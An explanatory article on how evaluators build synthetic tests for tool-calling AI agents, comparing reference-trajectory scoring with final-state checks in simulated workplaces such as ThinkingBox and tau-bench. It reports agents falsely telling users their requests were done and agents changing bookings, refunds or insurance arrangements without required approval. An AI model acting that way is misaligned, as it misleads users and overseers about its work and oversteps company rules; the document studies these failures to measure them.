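# Synthetic data for evaluating AI agents that plan and call external tools across multi-step workflows

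## What a test of a tool-using agent has to check

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. A language model alone, the kind of system behind a chatbot, only takes in and produces text, while an agent can also look up a hotel booking, change it, pay a refund or close a support request. Companies that want to hand such work to an agent need to know whether it does the work properly before it serves real customers. Evaluators therefore build synthetic tests, for which they invent the tasks, records, tools and often the customers.

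An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software, each made of a function name and arguments. To add a note to a booking, for instance, the agent sends the name of the function that modifies bookings, the booking's reference number and the text of the note. The software returns a result or an error message, which the agent reads before choosing its next action. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. The backend state is the contents of the databases and files that the tools read and change. A trajectory is the full record, in order, of the messages, tool calls and tool results in one attempt.

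*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete trajectory from ThinkingBox, a system Microsoft built to run agents in invented workplaces and check the results. A traveller, Marcus Reid, asks for a quiet room. The agent, running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, searches the hotel company's policies twice, then asks Reid for his booking reference and email address. It uses these to make four lookups: the booking, Reid's customer profile, his account in the support system, and any support tickets about the booking. It finds an open ticket for the same request. It then adds "quiet room" to the booking, marks the ticket solved, and writes to Reid that the hotel will do its best but cannot guarantee the room. Two of the agent's eight tool calls changed the backend state.

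The order of those calls mattered. The agent needed the reference both to look up the booking and to run the search that gave it the ticket's number. Planning means choosing and ordering steps that depend on one another like this. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates it from tool use, which concerns a single call: whether the agent needs a tool, which one, and with what arguments. An agent can be good at single calls and still plan badly. Even in the successful run above, GPT-5.4 sent the booking change and the ticket update together, so it recorded the ticket as solved before it knew whether the booking had changed. Both calls went through, but if the booking change had failed, the ticket would have been wrong.

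### Two hotel bookings

The simplest way to test a language model is to give it an input and compare its output with a good answer. This works for translation or arithmetic, where the output is the work being tested. An agent's final message is mostly a report on work done elsewhere and can be wrong, so a test also has to check the work itself. Mohammadi and colleagues compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

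Microsoft has published two cases from ThinkingBox in which an input-output test would probably have passed a failed attempt. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (2026) opens with another quiet-room request. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and says it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. The traveller would discover this at check-in. Microsoft presents the case as an illustration and does not name a model or report how often the failure happened.

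The second case, from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), involves a traveller who has booked a hotel suite for $1,450 and wants a deluxe room instead. Under the company's rules, a manager must first approve the change. Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download, made the change without that approval in 15 of 20 attempts. The agent moved the booking to the deluxe room, paid a refund, closed the support ticket as solved and told the traveller the change had been made.

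The two failures call for different checks. A tester can find the missing quiet-room request by comparing the agent's message with the booking. The room change would pass that comparison because the message was accurate. The agent had changed the room and refunded the money, but nobody had approved it. To catch that failure, a tester has to know the company's rule and what the records would look like if the agent had followed it.

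Failed attempts often look finished, at least on these tasks. Li and colleagues reexamined about 80,000 failed attempts in ThinkingBox. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one tool call of the kind that changes records and had then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no error message. Quick automatic tests tend to rely on crude signals like normal endings and error-free calls. A person who read the whole transcript and checked it against the policy would catch many of these failures.

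### How errors add up over many steps

An agent is more likely to fail a long task than any single step in it. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors at different steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance that it completes *n* steps without error is then *p*ⁿ. With 95% success per step, it would complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time. With 99% success per step, that rises to 82%. To complete 95% of its 20-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

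Neither assumption usually holds. Errors are seldom independent, and the dependence can make the true figure higher or lower. Errors sometimes cluster in the same attempts. In the extreme case, an agent gets every step wrong in 5% of its attempts and every step right in the rest, so its success rate is 95% both per step and per task. In a milder case, an agent misreads a rule and therefore gets several steps wrong, as when Qwen3.8-27B changed the room, paid the refund and closed the ticket.

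Agents can also do worse than their success rates on separate steps suggest, because later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that copies the wrong date can carry out every later step correctly and still book the wrong night. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) contains 32 everyday projects in which later stages depend on earlier decisions, computed values and files. Under identical scoring, agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a complete project than on the same subtasks alone. A success rate measured on isolated steps will therefore tend to overstate how well an agent does them in sequence. The strongest model tested completed only 38.5% of subtasks even with a fuller harness (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory and runs the attempt), and no agent finished a whole project.

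An agent is more likely to finish a task if it can repair its mistakes. If the agent in the 20-step example noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing would rise from 36% to about 60%. The 18 models that Li and colleagues tested averaged between one and three tool errors per attempt. Some tool errors are harmless. In one successful attempt, a customer wanted to join a membership scheme, and the agent's search for membership details returned an error because the customer had no membership yet. The agent carried on and enrolled the customer.

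Agents do not recover reliably, though. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their main fault, and in 80% of them on average, the agent met a tool error, an unmet precondition or a fruitless lookup and did not recover. In one such attempt, an employee asked for more access to an internal system. The tool rejected the agent's request because the employee already had some access, but the agent told him that it had updated his access. The agent may be unable to undo other mistakes, such as a refund that has already reached the customer.

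The 36% figure is a useful warning about long tasks but a poor forecast, so an evaluator who wants to know how often an agent finishes a 20-step task has to run that task.

### The five parts of a synthetic test

To run a whole task, an evaluator needs more than a question and an answer. Li and colleagues describe each task as a tuple, that is, an ordered list, of five parts:

*x* = (*b*₀, *g*, *T*, *U*, *C*)

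Here *b*₀ is the initial backend state, *g* is the user's goal and *T* is the set of tools. *U* is the simulated user, a language model instructed to play the person the agent serves. *C* is a set of checks, small programs that each return pass or fail at the end. The agent passes the task only if it passes every check.

The table gives the five parts for both hotel cases. Microsoft describes the quiet-room task in detail. For the room change, Kundu and Milletari give the request, the rule and the wrong result. The other entries follow from Li and colleagues' general description of ThinkingBox's travel tasks.

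| Part | Room change | Quiet room |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | A $1,450 booking for a suite, with its payment; no manager's approval | A booking with an empty special-requests field; an open support ticket |
| User's goal | Move from the suite to a deluxe room | A quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines |
| Tools | Functions that read or change bookings, payments, customer profiles and support tickets | The same |
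| Simulated user | A cooperative traveller who answers questions and keeps to one goal | A traveller who gives the booking reference and the details of the preference only when asked |
| Checks | Booking and payment unchanged while approval is missing; ticket in the state that policy requires | Preference on the booking; ticket solved with the right resolution; reply makes clear that the room is not guaranteed |

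The tuple has no separate symbol for company policy, which the agent receives with its instructions. For the travel tasks, the policy is 3,684 words long, so the agent has to notice the rule about a manager's approval among many others, as a new employee would.

The agent sees only the customer's messages, the policy and whatever its tools return. It does not see the whole database, the facts that the simulated user holds back, or the checks. In the quiet-room task, it cannot know that a ticket already exists until it searches for one, and it can learn the booking reference only by asking. Li and colleagues therefore model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choosing actions with incomplete information about a changing situation. If the opening message contained every fact, the test could not measure whether an agent asks for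 what it needs, and an agent that could read the checks could copy the expected result.

The simulated user sees even less, only the conversation and its own private facts. Without tool calls or records, it cannot tell a false confirmation from a true one. Li and colleagues print a failed attempt in which a customer asks about a missing parcel. The agent finds her support ticket and reads out its status, but never puts the ticket on hold, although policy requires it. The simulated customer replies, "Thanks, that solves it." An evaluator who scored customer satisfaction would have counted the attempt as a success.

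### Why evaluators invent the data

A company with enough recorded cases from real use may need little else for a test, but often it cannot use them. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) points out that logs of real use may contain sensitive or proprietary information, such as emails and travel details. ThinkingBox's builders faced this problem with a confidential collection of support cases from businesses, so they wrote new tasks on the same patterns, with fictional companies and invented names, ticket numbers and database rows. They kept the links between records, so that an insurance policy still belongs to particular drivers, vehicles and claims. Without those links, a check could not tell the right action from the same action on the wrong customer's record.

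Evaluators also use synthetic data because real data is scarce. Before launch, when a company most needs to test its agent, it has few or no records of the agent at work. Even a large collection may hold few examples of the situations that worry its owner most. Wang and colleagues give the example of a company that has real data from a controlled setting, with hardly any outliers, and adds synthetic ones to see how its product handles them. An evaluator who needs more cases of a particular kind can write them, such as fifty bookings that require a manager's approval.

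Evaluators also cannot reset a real system between attempts. Once an agent has changed a real booking and refunded real money, the next attempt starts from a different booking. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 attempts per model, and every attempt had to begin from the same records. Otherwise, a room the agent changed to deluxe in the first attempt would still be deluxe in the second, which would no longer test the same task. With invented records and tools, the evaluator can restore the starting state and run the task again without affecting real customers.

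Invented tasks may not resemble real ones. Li and colleagues do not claim that their 507 tasks represent business work as a whole.

Evaluators disagree about how to build these tests and what to score. Some store a correct sequence of tool calls with each task and compare the agent's calls with it. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, which grades the records an agent leaves behind and gives little weight to what the agent writes. Other evaluators use language models to generate tasks, tools and records because they want far more tests than people can write. Still others doubt that invented tools and customers can stand in for real ones, and insist on real tools and people. Evidence can help settle much of the dispute by showing how closely generated tasks match the real tasks they replace, whether simulated users behave like people, and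 what a score for the final state misses that a score for each step would catch, or the reverse. Evaluators also disagree about whether to report average success or success on every attempt, and about how far a score can rise without the agent's work improving.

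## The case for comparing tool calls with a reference sequence

The most direct way to grade an agent is to compare its tool calls with a stored correct sequence, called the reference trajectory. For the quiet-room request, the reference trajectory might contain calls to look up the booking, search for the support ticket, change the booking and close the ticket, each with the right arguments.

Comparing tool calls with a reference sequence takes little work, because a program can check each call without a booking system to run it on or a language model to judge it. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, compare calls by their syntax and point out that this method scales easily to thousands of functions. An evaluator who had to build a working version of each function could cover far fewer.

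An agent that works in steps also needs tool results, but the evaluator can store those too. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on routing tool-calling work between models, describes tests that run one turn at a time. The model receives the correct history up to that turn, including past tool results, and its next calls must match the reference, so no tool has to run. However, an early mistake can't affect later turns in such a test, so the score, like any success rate for isolated steps, will tend to overstate the agent's ability.

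The best argument for comparing calls is that it shows where an attempt went wrong. If an agent closes the wrong support ticket, the database shows only that the wrong ticket was closed. The calls show whether the agent searched under the wrong customer, skipped the search, or found the right ticket and then sent a different ticket number. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adds that a correct final answer can hide bad tool use, because a model sometimes calls the wrong tools and then answers correctly from what it learned in training.

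### Measuring the match

Suppose the reference *R* has *m* calls and the agent's sequence *P* has *n*. The evaluator pairs each of the agent's calls with at most one matching reference call, and |*M*| is the number of pairs. Then:

precision = |*M*| / *n*

recall = |*M*| / *m*

Precision falls when the agent makes calls that aren't in the reference, and recall falls when it omits calls that are. F1, their harmonic mean, combines the two in one number.

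The scores depend on what counts as a match. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) offers three settings: the same tool name, the same name with at least the reference's arguments, or the same name with exactly those arguments. If an agent uses the right tool to add a note but adds it to the wrong booking, the call matches only under the first setting.

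Pairing the agent's calls with reference calls in the order they arrive can also miss valid matches. Suppose the reference contains a hotel search for Paris and another for Paris with four stars, and the evaluator permits extra arguments. If the agent makes both searches, starting with the four-star one, the evaluator could match that search to the plain Paris entry and leave the agent's other search unmatched. Arora and colleagues avoid this by finding the pairing with the most matches.

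Argument match is the share of the reference's argument values that the agent filled in correctly. *Agent WARPP* (2025), which studies agents that follow set workflows, gives credit for each correct value. *RS-Claw* (2026), which studies agents that analyse satellite and aerial images, gives credit for a step only if the tool and every argument match. A call with three of four arguments right scores 75% under *Agent WARPP*'s rule and zero under *RS-Claw*'s.

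Four more measures compare the sequences as wholes:

- **Exact-order match** is 1 if *P* and *R* are identical and 0 otherwise.
- **In-order match** is LCS(*P*, *R*) / *m*. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the largest number of reference calls that appear in the right relative order, with other calls permitted in between.
- **Any-order match** is the share of reference calls that appear anywhere in *P*, which is the same as recall.
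- **Normalised edit distance** is *d*(*P*, *R*) / max(*m*, *n*), where *d* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Edit similarity is 1 minus this distance.

Papers differ in what they call "exact match". *GRAFT* (2026), on planning tool sequences, uses the term for the all-or-nothing test above, while *RS-Claw* uses it for the share of positions where the two sequences agree.

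Take a reference of A, B, C, D. The table scores four faulty attempts by tool name alone.

| Agent's calls | Fault | Precision | Any-order match (recall) | Exact-order match | In-order match | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | Two calls swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 |
| A, B, D | C missing | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 |
| A, B, X, D | Wrong tool instead of C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 |
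| A, B, X, C, D | One extra call | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 |

Exact-order match gives all four attempts the same score, but precision, recall and in-order match together distinguish them. This is the diagnostic advantage that supporters of this approach have in mind. Edit similarity gives the swapped sequence the lowest score, below an attempt that leaves out a step.

Whether the swap deserves a penalty depends on whether C needs B's output. In the quiet-room task, A looks up the booking, B searches for a support ticket, C adds the room preference and D closes the ticket. Adding the preference requires nothing from the ticket search, so A, C, B, D is as good as the reference. In the room-change task, A looks up the booking, B checks for a manager's approval, C moves the traveller to the deluxe room and D refunds the difference. Here the swap means the agent changed the room before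 it knew whether it was allowed to. Every score in the table's first row is the same for both tasks.

Checking arguments helps catch some swaps. If C required a room number returned by B, an agent that called C too early would have to guess the number, and the comparison would usually expose the guess. The comparison would not expose the missing approval, because every argument in the room change could be correct. To catch that error, the evaluator has to record that C depends on B.

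### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), by Patil and colleagues, is the best-known test of tool calling. It began with single requests. A program parses each call into its function name and arguments and checks them against stored lists of accepted values, without running anything. Version 2 added functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source users, version 3 added multi-turn conversations, and version 4, the current one, added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

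Version 4's multi-turn part has 800 scored items in four categories of 200. According to *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026), the base and long-context items give the agent everything it needs, while the other two categories are altered versions of the same scenarios. In one, a necessary function is missing for one turn, and in the other, the user leaves out a necessary value. Each item has a scripted user, who delivers fixed lines in order, and one reference trajectory with the expected calls for every turn.

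The agent works in eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and travel booking. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the code of the release of March 2026 to establish how it grades a turn. The checker runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes only if it meets two conditions:

1. The visible state of both copies is the same.
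2. Every result that the reference calls returned in that turn also appears among the agent's results so far, in any order.

The second condition covers lookups, such as reading an account balance. Lookups change no records, so an agent that skipped them could still pass if only states were compared. An item passes only if all its turns pass, and a turn fails automatically if its reference contains a call and the agent makes none.

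BFCL's multi-turn part therefore compares what the calls did and returned, not the calls themselves. The code still contains a check on the order of calls, but it is inactive, and extra calls are not penalized unless they alter the final state. The reference trajectory is still used to compute the right outcome. Comparing outcomes is a considerable concession to critics of call matching, and it gives up the main saving in labor, since someone had to program all eight services.

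It also makes the grading depend on one author's idea of the solution. Liu and Han note that an agent can fail an item by writing a value in a different notation or by finishing work a turn earlier than scripted. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 200 BFCL version 4 attempts by one model, MiniMax-M2.7. The experts disagreed with 40 of the official verdicts. Some attempts had failed over punctuation or over records unrelated to the request. The team offers a rival benchmark, and one model's errors may not be typical, but a 20% error rate would be larger than most differences between leading models.

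The scripted user causes a different problem when a function or value is missing and the agent ought to ask for it. The reference for that turn is empty and the checker skips it, so an agent that guesses gets the same result as one that asks. Liu and Han matched 223 of these turns with their complete versions and recorded whether seven models attempted a change only when they had what they needed. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 decided best, with 80.7% correct against 50% for chance, but ranked sixth of seven in the official scores on the incomplete items. When Liu and Han added an instruction to act without asking, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but its decisions did not detectably improve.

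Multi-turn scores are still well below 100%. In Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, published in November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 64.9% over the four categories, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, averaged 70.1%. The order reversed when the researchers also failed attempts that repeated a change or made a destructive call, such as a deletion or payment, that was not in the reference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then averaged 59.1% and Llama-xLAM-2-8B 53.6%. Their $100 budget did not cover Anthropic's larger models, so these figures do not show what the strongest systems can do.

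Models find single calls much easier than multi-turn tasks. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that in version 4, the open model Qwen3-32B got about 96% of simple Python calls right but only 38.5% to 63.5% of items in three multi-turn categories. Call matching is most trustworthy on short requests with one sensible answer, and models have nearly mastered many of those. The official total has accordingly shifted away from them, and *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) lists its weights as 40% for web search and memory, 30% for multi-turn items and 30% for everything else.

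### TRAJECT-Bench

He et al. kept the comparison of calls and built a large test around it, released in October 2025. They took 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services, in ten areas such as travel, finance and music. They ran each tool to confirm that it worked, rewrote vague descriptions, and removed duplicate tools. The finished test has 5,670 queries.

Some queries need parallel calls, which do not depend on one another. For these, a language model proposed a fixed number of calls, typically three to ten or more, and then wrote two requests for the same set. The simple request states what to look up and with which settings, while the hard one hints at these details. For example, "sort hotels by review score" becomes a wish for hotels with a good record.

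Other queries need sequential calls, in which each tool uses the previous tool's output. He and colleagues found that a language model struggled to invent such chains from scratch. So they drew a graph with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output could be the second's input, and wrote chains by hand that followed the arrows. A language model then filled in details such as city names. The researchers checked both kinds of query automatically and with human reviewers.

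Exact match here means that the agent called exactly the tools in the reference, regardless of the arguments. Inclusion is the share of reference tools that the agent called, and a separate usage score compares arguments. A language model also compares the final answer with a stored one. Without access to the reference calls, it rates how well the agent's calls could satisfy the request. The table gives percentages for six of the ten models tested, all from 2025 and well behind current ones.

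| Model | Simple parallel, exact match | Hard parallel, exact match | Hard parallel, inclusion | Sequential, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 85.1 | 44.2 | 65.2 | 80.7 |
| Claude-4 | 84.6 | 44.5 | 66.8 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 66.9 | 82.5 |
| Kimi-k2 | 81.5 | 32.1 | 66.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT5-mini | 81.7 | 15.5 | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| Claude-3.7 | 67.6 | 13.5 | 55.4 | 58.3 |

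Indirect wording lowered these models' scores far more than dependence between steps did. Gemini-2.5-pro lost 4 points when it had to chain tools and 41 when it had to work out what the user wanted. Scores also fell as tasks got longer, most steeply between three and five tools.

Narrow references probably explain some of the failures on hard requests, but not most of them. A request for hotels with a good record, for example, could reasonably lead to a different tool from the one in the reference. But when a model rated the calls without the reference, Claude-4's average rating also fell, from 8.5 to 4.9, which is some evidence that narrow references aren't the main cause.

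One experiment shows how this comparison helps diagnose failures. When there are more than a thousand tools, developers often use a search program to choose a few to show the agent. When He and colleagues did this for hard requests, Claude-4's exact match fell from 44.5% to about 3%. The search had found only 58% of the tools the tasks needed, so the agent usually could not have made the right calls. A score for the final answer would also have fallen, but it would not have shown that the search caused the drop.

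### Tasks with several correct paths

The main objection to comparing tool calls with a reference sequence is that many tasks have more than one correct solution. An agent can move a file with a single command, or copy it, check the copy and delete the original. Five independent lookups can run in 120 different orders. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park et al. (2026) found requests in an existing benchmark that had several valid routes, although the benchmark stored only one, and they argue that writing out every valid route would take too many resources. He et al. reduced the problem by removing duplicate tools, but a company's real tools often overlap.

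Any-order matching handles all 120 orders without extra work, but it may accept a harmful swap. To check order only where it matters, evaluators can store dependencies instead of a sequence. Arora and colleagues write a reference as a list of turns, where [[a, b], [c]] means that a and b are independent and c must wait for both. They then count how often an agent sends dependent calls together. GPT-5.4's successful quiet-room run would lose points on this measure if the reference put the ticket update after the booking change, because the agent sent both at once. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a test with images as well as text, also checks order only between calls where one causes or enables the other.

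A dependency graph shows which of the two swaps in the earlier example is valid. In the quiet-room task, B and C each depend on A, and D depends on both B and C, so the sequence A, C, B, D is valid. In the room-change task, C depends on B, so the same sequence is invalid. However, someone has to specify the dependencies correctly, and an agent that reaches the goal with other tools still fails if the graph covers only one solution.

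Storing several reference sequences allows for agents that use different tools to complete the same task. Arora and colleagues let an evaluator list alternative routes and score the agent against whichever fits best. They warn that this biases the score upward, because the program picks the route after seeing what the agent did. An attempt that mixes pieces of two routes and completes neither can still closely resemble one of them. The evaluator also has to think of the routes in advance, which is feasible for moving a file but much less so for a 20-step project.

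Kim and colleagues drop the reference path altogether. Their method, TRACE, stores each tool call with its input and result in an "evidence bank", and a language model uses the bank to grade three things:

- **Efficiency.** After a correct final answer, the judge picks out the smallest set of evidence that supports it. Efficiency is the size of that set divided by the size of the whole bank, so an agent that made ten calls and needed seven scores 0.7.
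- **Hallucination.** For each step, the judge decides whether the agent's stated reasoning follows from the evidence gathered so far. The score is the share of steps where it does not. Correct knowledge from the model's training counts as a hallucination if no tool supplied it.
- **Adaptivity.** After a tool fails, the judge decides whether the agent noticed and tried a sensible alternative.

To test the judge, Kim and colleagues took correct trajectories from the benchmark GTA, added other valid orderings, and inserted superfluous steps, unsupported claims and tool failures. With the evidence bank, five judge models identified superfluous steps with 70% to 95% accuracy, 4 to 15 points higher than with the plain transcript. The bank hardly changed how well most judges assessed adaptivity. On a second benchmark, the bank improved efficiency judgments by less than 2 points for three of the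 five models and slightly worsened them for one.

The most relevant test of the objection used tasks with several equally good orderings, all of which should score 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, TRACE gave these orderings an average of 98.7, with a standard deviation of 1.3. An earlier method, which checks whether each step is consistent with the previous one, gave an average of 77.3, with a standard deviation of 10.0. So a judge can avoid penalising harmless differences in order, at least when researchers planted the faults it has to find.

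TRACE also distinguished between agents with similar accuracy. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen-72B each answered 52% to 53% of GTA's tasks correctly. After choosing an unavailable tool, o3-mini found a sensible alternative only 63% of the time, compared with about 80% for the other two, but it made the fewest unsupported claims. However, the scores depend on which model is the judge. Llama-3.1-8B's efficiency score was 0.74 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 0.46 with o3-mini.

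GTA's tasks mostly end in an answer, and TRACE grades the evidence for that answer. TRACE is less suited to tasks that change records. When Qwen3.8-27B made a room change without approval, tool results supported each claim in its closing message. A judge that checked only for unsupported claims, wasted calls and poor recovery would probably have found little wrong. The important error was a missing call, and a judge has no reason to check for that call without a reference sequence, a company rule or a correct set of records to compare with.

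## The case for checking the final state of a simulated workplace

An evaluator can store the correct final records with each task instead of the correct calls. When the agent finishes, a program compares the records the agent left with the stored ones. In the stored records for the room change, the suite is still booked and no refund has been paid, so Qwen3.8-27B's attempt fails regardless of which calls it made.

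Supporters of this approach argue that the records are what affect the customer and the company. For example, hotel staff at check-in see the booking but not the agent's message or its list of calls. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), a study of the damage agents do to databases, follows the rule "The agent's account is never evidence" and scores each trial from the state before and after it.

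Comparing records also avoids the main objection to comparing calls, which is that many tasks have several correct paths. Test designers don't have to list those paths in advance. As Microsoft points out, an agent can read the support ticket first, skip the customer's profile, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error, and still pass if the final records are correct.

Comparing final records penalizes extra calls only when they cause unwanted side effects. A side effect is any lasting change an attempt makes to the backend state, intended or not. When an evaluator compares calls instead, precision falls by the same amount whether the agent's extra call is a harmless lookup or a second refund. When an evaluator compares records, the lookup doesn't affect the result, but the second refund fails the attempt. Li and colleagues found extra, unintended side effects in 43% of the failed ThinkingBox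 attempts they reexamined.

To grade this way, an evaluator needs a code-backed world, which is a test environment whose tools are real programs acting on synthetic records. The evaluator has to control the starting records and every means of changing them. Otherwise, something other than the agent might have caused a wrong record at the end.

### Earlier designs

τ-bench, released in 2024, puts the agent at the customer-service desk of an airline or an online shop. Each of its 165 tasks has a simulated user, and each desk has a written policy. In one airline example, a traveller wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The ticket is basic economy, which the policy does not let the agent change, but the traveller bought it less than 24 hours ago, so the agent may cancel it. At the end, the grader compares the database with one annotated state, the records that a correct agent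 would have left. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models that uses the benchmark's successor, describes the comparison as an exact match.

AppWorld, also from 2024, has simplified versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. The agent writes code that calls them. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's 750 tasks take 9.8 calls on average, and each task has several handwritten assertions that the final database must satisfy. Li and colleagues say these tests accept alternative solutions and detect collateral changes. An agent that repays a friend through Venmo but also deletes an unrelated email should therefore fail.

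Comparing the final state with a complete target state catches any departure from the target, including those its author didn't anticipate, but it can reject harmless differences. Assertions allow harmless differences but catch only the changes their author thought to rule out. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) probes for such gaps by repeating a write in an AppWorld solution and checking whether the modified solution still passes the tests. Evaluators can test a full comparison in a similar way. Before the database-damage study began, its researchers injected known damage into every database system and required their comparison to detect it.

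Apple's ToolSandbox (2024) adds tools that depend on the state of the world in ways the user never mentions. In one task from Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. In harder versions, the agent can't turn the service on until it has turned off low-battery mode. The graders define milestones, events that must happen, and minefields, events that must not. The text-message task has four milestones:

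1. The settings database shows cellular service as on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called the message tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

A program scores how closely each milestone matches a turn of the attempt, from 0 to 1. It looks for the pairing of milestones and turns that has the highest average score and keeps the milestones in the required order. If the agent triggers a minefield, the whole score is 0. Minefields appear mostly in tasks that the agent cannot complete. In one such task, the agent cannot find out the current time, so it would have to guess the time to call the tool that computes time differences.

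Two of the four milestones are tool calls, so ToolSandbox is a compromise between comparing calls and comparing records. It can show how far a failed attempt got. Lu and colleagues criticised τ-bench for requiring a single predetermined sequence of actions. This overstates the problem, because a different sequence passes if it leaves the same records, but the criticism holds for requests with more than one acceptable outcome.

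In all these tests, only the agent can change anything. That works for refunds but not for phone support, where the customer has to restart the device or turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecom desk where the simulated user also has tools. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the user has 30 for a simulated phone.

The telecom tasks are built from small parts. Each part has a function that creates a fault, such as turning on airplane mode, a function that repairs it, and an assertion about the result, such as "the phone has service". Combining parts from 15 groups produced 2,285 tasks, of which a balanced set of 114 was kept. For every task, a program confirmed that the assertions hold only after all the repairs are done, so every stored solution passes its own task's checks.

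In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

### How Microsoft built ThinkingBox

Microsoft released ThinkingBox in August 2026 with 507 tasks. It follows τ-bench's basic design. Its agents work for five fictional organisations: an online electronics shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, the internal IT desk of a digital bank, and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm. Li and colleagues built each domain in three stages.

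The process began with templates for recurring kinds of work, such as refunds, booking changes, insurance claims and software access requests. Every template needed a practical goal, tools, rules limiting what the agent could do, and an outcome that a program could verify.

The second stage turned the templates into tasks with concrete records, a simulated user and checks. The records include the history around a request, such as an earlier ticket, a failed payment or an approval. An agent that always opens a new support ticket will therefore fail whenever one already exists.

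The correct final state depends on the written policy as much as on the customer's request. In one insurance task, Maria Rodriguez is seven days late with a $210 payment and asks for an extension. Customers at her level may have two payment arrangements in 12 months, and she has already had two, so the correct final state contains no extension. In a failed attempt that Li and colleagues print, the agent looked up her history, which showed two arrangements, and granted a third anyway. None of its changes to the records produced an error, but the attempt failed because the billing record showed three arrangements and the stored record showed two.

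The simulated user has a fixed opening message and private facts to reveal only when the agent asks. In a retail task, Taylor Brooks opens by asking to join the shop's membership scheme for the free shipping and reward points. The private notes add a full name and an email address, which the agent needs to find the account. The same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the user for every agent. It is instructed to copy names, numbers and dates exactly from its notes or the conversation, and to answer "I don't know" when it has no information to give. It can send at most ten messages after the opening one.

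In the third stage, filtering, Li and colleagues ran every task and removed those with broken tools, contradictory records, ambiguous goals or outcomes that no program could verify. They also removed tasks whose checks depended on a particular sequence of calls and tasks whose conversations repeatedly failed to end. Reviewers then inspected each remaining task by hand and confirmed, among other things, that its checks rejected an agent that did nothing.

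Reviewers also read full transcripts of agents' attempts. They revised a task only when a transcript revealed a defect in the task or its checks, not just because a model failed it. This was sensible, since removing every task the agents failed would have made the test easy.

Each attempt runs in its own isolated session, so many attempts at the same task can run at once without affecting one another. A program called the session proxy starts fresh copies of the domain's tools and loads the initial records. It passes the agent's calls to the tools during the conversation, collects the changes at the end, and shuts everything down, even after a crash. The agent can't see the functions that load the records and collect the changes.

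### Grading a partial refund

ThinkingBox grades an attempt in two steps. It first extracts the side effects *e* by comparing the initial state *s*₀ with the final state *s*_T, using the trajectory *ρ* where a check needs it. It then multiplies the results of the task's *m* checks:

*V*(*x*, *ρ*) = *c*₁(*s*_T, *e*, *ρ*) × *c*₂(*s*_T, *e*, *ρ*) × … × *c*_m(*s*_T, *e*, *ρ*)

Each check *c* returns 1 or 0, so the verdict *V* is 1 only if every check passes.

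ThinkingBox's retail tasks include partial refunds. As an invented example, suppose a customer ordered a $40 kettle and a $60 toaster and wants to return the kettle, which the shop's policy allows. The agent finds the order, refunds $40 and closes the support ticket, but marks both items as returned.

| Check | Required at the end | What the agent left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*₁: the order | Kettle marked as returned | Kettle marked as returned | 1 |
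| *c*₂: the payment | One refund of $40 | One refund of $40 | 1 |
| *c*₃: everything else | Toaster and all unrelated records unchanged | Toaster marked as returned | 0 |
| *c*₄: the ticket | Solved | Solved | 1 |

The verdict is 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. The customer received the right amount and would probably be satisfied, but the shop's records list a pending return for a toaster the customer still owns. If it breaks, the customer may have trouble claiming on the warranty.

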